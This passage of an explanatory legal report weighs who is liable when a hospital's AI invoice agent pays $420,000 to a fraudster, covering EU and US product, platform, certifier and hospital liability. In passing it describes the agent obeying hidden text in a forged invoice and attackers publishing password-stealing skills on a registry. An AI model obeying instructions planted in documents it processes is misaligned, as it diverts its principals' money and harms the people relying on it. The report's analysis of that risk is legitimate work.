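The 2026 amendments change this for some companies. If the same company makes both the AI model and the system built on it, the EU's AI Office usually supervises it. Under the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Office is then responsible for any outside assessment the Act requires. The Commission assigns the assessment to a notified body, and the provider pays. That resembles Gujarat's current system, in which factories pay for audits but don't choose the auditor. The amendments also add agentic AI to the categories for which an assessor can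 seek designation.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The amendments, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market by those dates can remain exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, which could affect a public hospital.

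Breaking the Act can lead to fines, but the Act doesn't itself compensate a hospital for stolen money. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier for people and organisations to sue over harm from AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. That reply is weak in the case of the invoice agent, because the Act doesn't treat the agent as high-risk or provide compensation for the loss.

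### Product liability in the EU

Under product liability, an injured person can be compensated without proving that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and counts software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (9 December in the original text, corrected in May 2026).

The hospital can't use the EU directive to recover the $420,000. Only natural persons can claim under it, and it excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. Under its preamble, purely financial loss doesn't trigger liability by itself.

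A patient might have a claim. Suppose the agent paid the fraudster instead of the supplier of dialysis fluid, the supplier stopped delivering, and a patient fell seriously ill. The patient could sue the seller and, if a fault in the AI model made the agent defective, possibly the model's maker too. The seller would lose several of the defences it has against the hospital:

- A contract can't limit what it owes the patient.
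- It owes no less because the fraudster also contributed to the harm.
- It remains responsible for defects in updates under its control, so it can't escape by showing that the agent was safe when first sold.
- If it refuses to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to, the court presumes that the agent was defective.

The patient would still have to show that the wrong payment led to the illness. If the complexity of the technology makes that excessively difficult, a court can presume the link once the patient shows it is likely. The seller could argue that the hospital should have noticed the missed payment or bought fluid elsewhere. It could also argue that people don't expect accounting software to provide safety by resisting fraud. No court has ruled on such a case under the new directive.

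The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which would cover a volunteer's skill on ClawHub. A seller that builds the skill into its agent is still responsible for the whole agent. If a hospital employee adds the skill without the seller's consent, the seller has a much better defence.

The rules also depend on national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished adopting the directive and five countries had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). A patient generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so one in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older law.

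### European rules for online platforms

A marketplace operator can be liable under the directive if it presents itself as the agent's maker, imports the agent from a seller outside the EU, or acts as a distributor. A distributor is liable only if nobody can identify a responsible company in the EU, and it can avoid liability by naming one, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request. Reed Smith reports that Denmark proposes to keep a stricter rule, under which a distributor must prove that it didn't make the product dangerous.

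An operator that only connects buyers with sellers has more protection. When its platform sells to consumers, it can be liable like a distributor only if it makes the product look like its own or like one sold under its control. A listing that clearly names the seller would help the operator avoid this liability.

The Digital Services Act also requires the operator of a consumer marketplace to collect a business's contact details, proof of identity and payment account details before the business can sell there, and to make its best efforts to check that they are reliable. Small platforms are mostly exempt. These checks could have made it harder for the ClawHavoc attackers to open new accounts, but they apply only to platforms where consumers buy from traders, which probably excludes a free registry. They also don't cover a catalogue that sells only to businesses or institutions such as hospitals.

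A separate rule in the same act covers hosting services more widely. A host isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, as long as it removes the material promptly after finding out. Once someone has shown a registry that a skill steals passwords, the registry takes a much greater legal risk by leaving the skill online.

### Marketplaces in American courts

American product liability law would also be of little use to the hospital. Most states apply some version of the economic loss rule, which leaves purely financial losses to contract law. The injured patient would again have the better claim if a court agreed that the agent was a product, but whether software counts as a product is unsettled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the design of the chatbot Character.AI proceed against its maker, but didn't decide whether the chatbot was defective.

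Courts disagree about whether a marketplace is liable for harm caused by a seller's product. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a laptop battery bought on Amazon exploded and burned a customer in California. An appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable, because it had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped the parcel. In *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), a toddler in Texas swallowed a battery from a remote control that Amazon had also stored and shipped. The Texas Supreme Court ruled that Amazon wasn't a "seller" under state law because it had never owned the product.

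Neither *Bolger* nor *McMillan* involved software, but the reasoning in each could apply to an agent marketplace. The operator may take the payment, host the agent and control its connections, though it doesn't store physical goods. Under *Bolger*, those roles could make the operator look like part of the supply chain. The operator could point out, following *McMillan*, that the agent always belonged to its seller.

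Operators can also invoke Section 230, the 1996 provision that overrode the *Prodigy* decision. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. An open registry has a strong argument that a skill's text is such information. The protection is weaker if the claim concerns something other than publishing. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 didn't protect Amazon from a claim that it had sold a defective headlamp, but Amazon still won because it wasn't the seller under Maryland law.

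Section 230 may also not protect an operator that breaks its own promises. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), people who had lost money to fraudulent advertisers on Facebook argued that Meta had broken a promise in its terms to act against harmful content. A federal appeals court let the contract claims proceed but held that Section 230 barred the negligence claim. The hospital's best argument might therefore be that the operator broke a specific promise to review agents, which gives operators another reason to disclaim such promises.

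### *Mobley v. Workday* and audit laws

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software, and every one rejected him. He sued Workday, alleging that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it wasn't the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was its customers' "agent", a party that acts on another's behalf. Mobley alleged that the employers had delegated to Workday part of the decision to reject applicants. In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action for applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

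If the reasoning holds, the seller of an agent that ranks applicants could be directly answerable to the people it rejects, and so could the hospital that used it. The reasoning is much less useful for the stolen $420,000, because the ruling interprets discrimination laws that expressly extend to an employer's agents, and no similar statute clearly covers an invoice agent's payments.

Hiring is also one of the few areas where American law already requires an outside check. New York City forbids employers and employment agencies from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The duty falls on the employer, so the hospital couldn't rely on a marketplace badge alone.

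A California rule covers more companies but requires audits of cybersecurity instead. Businesses whose handling of personal data poses a significant security risk must be audited every year, and the first reports from the largest are due in 2028. The auditor must be independent but can be an employee. The rule could apply to many sellers and marketplace operators, but it generally doesn't apply to non-profit hospitals.

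### What does a certifier owe to people who trusted it?

The longest-running test of this question involves breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which filled them with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone it had declared. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system. After the fraud came to light in 2010 and PIP collapsed, women with the implants sued the certifier.

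A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and had never inspected those records or ordered tests of the implants. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a device might break the rules, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations. The court left national law to decide whether a patient could claim damages.

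Schmitt lost in Germany later that year. In 2020, in another case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that a certifier could in principle be liable to patients and sent the case back to a lower court. A Paris appeals court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, and the litigation continued. More than a decade after the implants left the market, courts had reached different results about the same certifier and the same fraud.

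The invoice agent's certifier would defend itself by citing the limits of its job. If it had tested 1,000 hostile invoices and the fraudster invented a new trick, it could say it had done what the standard required. It could also say it had certified a different version of the agent, or one with different permissions. Its defence would be weaker if earlier tests had shown that the agent obeyed hidden text and it had issued the certificate anyway. AIUC-1's certifier doesn't have a notified body's legal duties, so the European ruling would be only a rough guide.

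The hospital also has a harder case than the patients because it lost only money. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender relied on a borrower's accounts, which an audit firm had certified. New York's highest court refused to hold the firm liable to the lender for mere negligence, because that could expose auditors to claims from an unlimited number of strangers. Many states now allow such claims from a limited group of people whom the auditor meant to inform. A hospital could argue that it belongs to such a group because sellers buy agent certificates to show them to customers. A certifier that publishes its badge publicly would reply that this group is far too large.

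Physical injury can change the result. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal. A California appeals court let her sue the publisher for negligently endorsing them. It isn't clear whether courts would treat a certificate for an AI agent more like the magazine's seal or the lender's audit report.

### What the hospital owes to others

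While the hospital tries to recover its loss, the real supplier of dialysis fluid may still claim payment. In an American case from 2018, a criminal broke into a car dealer's email and sent a buyer false payment details, and the buyer sent about $736,000 to the wrong account. A federal appeals court sent the case back to determine whether either side had failed to take ordinary care. A hospital that never compared the bank details on an invoice with its own records could therefore have to pay twice if a fraudster had changed them.

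The hospital can't expect to avoid liability by blaming the software. Most American states have a law that lets software make a contract for its user even if no person reviewed the deal. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a fare, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The hospital also has legal duties when an agent handles patients' data. Under American health privacy law, it needs a contract with any seller that handles patient information on its behalf, and it must notify patients of most data breaches within 60 days. European law generally requires it to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours. A marketplace's approval doesn't remove these duties, although a record of careful checks may help the hospital show that it acted reasonably.

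| Party | Main duty | Exposure | Best defence | What courts have not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Keep its contract; supply a safe product | Often no more than a year's fees to the hospital; full damages to an injured patient in the EU | Liability limit against the hospital; weak causal link against the patient | Whether obeying a forged invoice makes an agent a defective product |
| Marketplace operator | Keep its own promises; act on harmful listings it knows about | Usually low, but higher if it sells the agent as its own | Disclaimers; its role as intermediary; Section 230 in the US | Whether hosting and controlling an agent makes it a seller or distributor |
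| Certifier | Test with reasonable care; follow up signs of a fault | Damages to people who relied on the certificate, in some countries and states | It met the standard; the hospital ran a different version or set-up | Whether it owes anything to a buyer who lost only money |
| Hospital | Pay its real suppliers; protect patient data; oversee high-risk agents in the EU | The stolen money, and possibly a second payment to the supplier | It took ordinary care, and someone else was careless | How much checking counts as ordinary care when an agent makes the payments |
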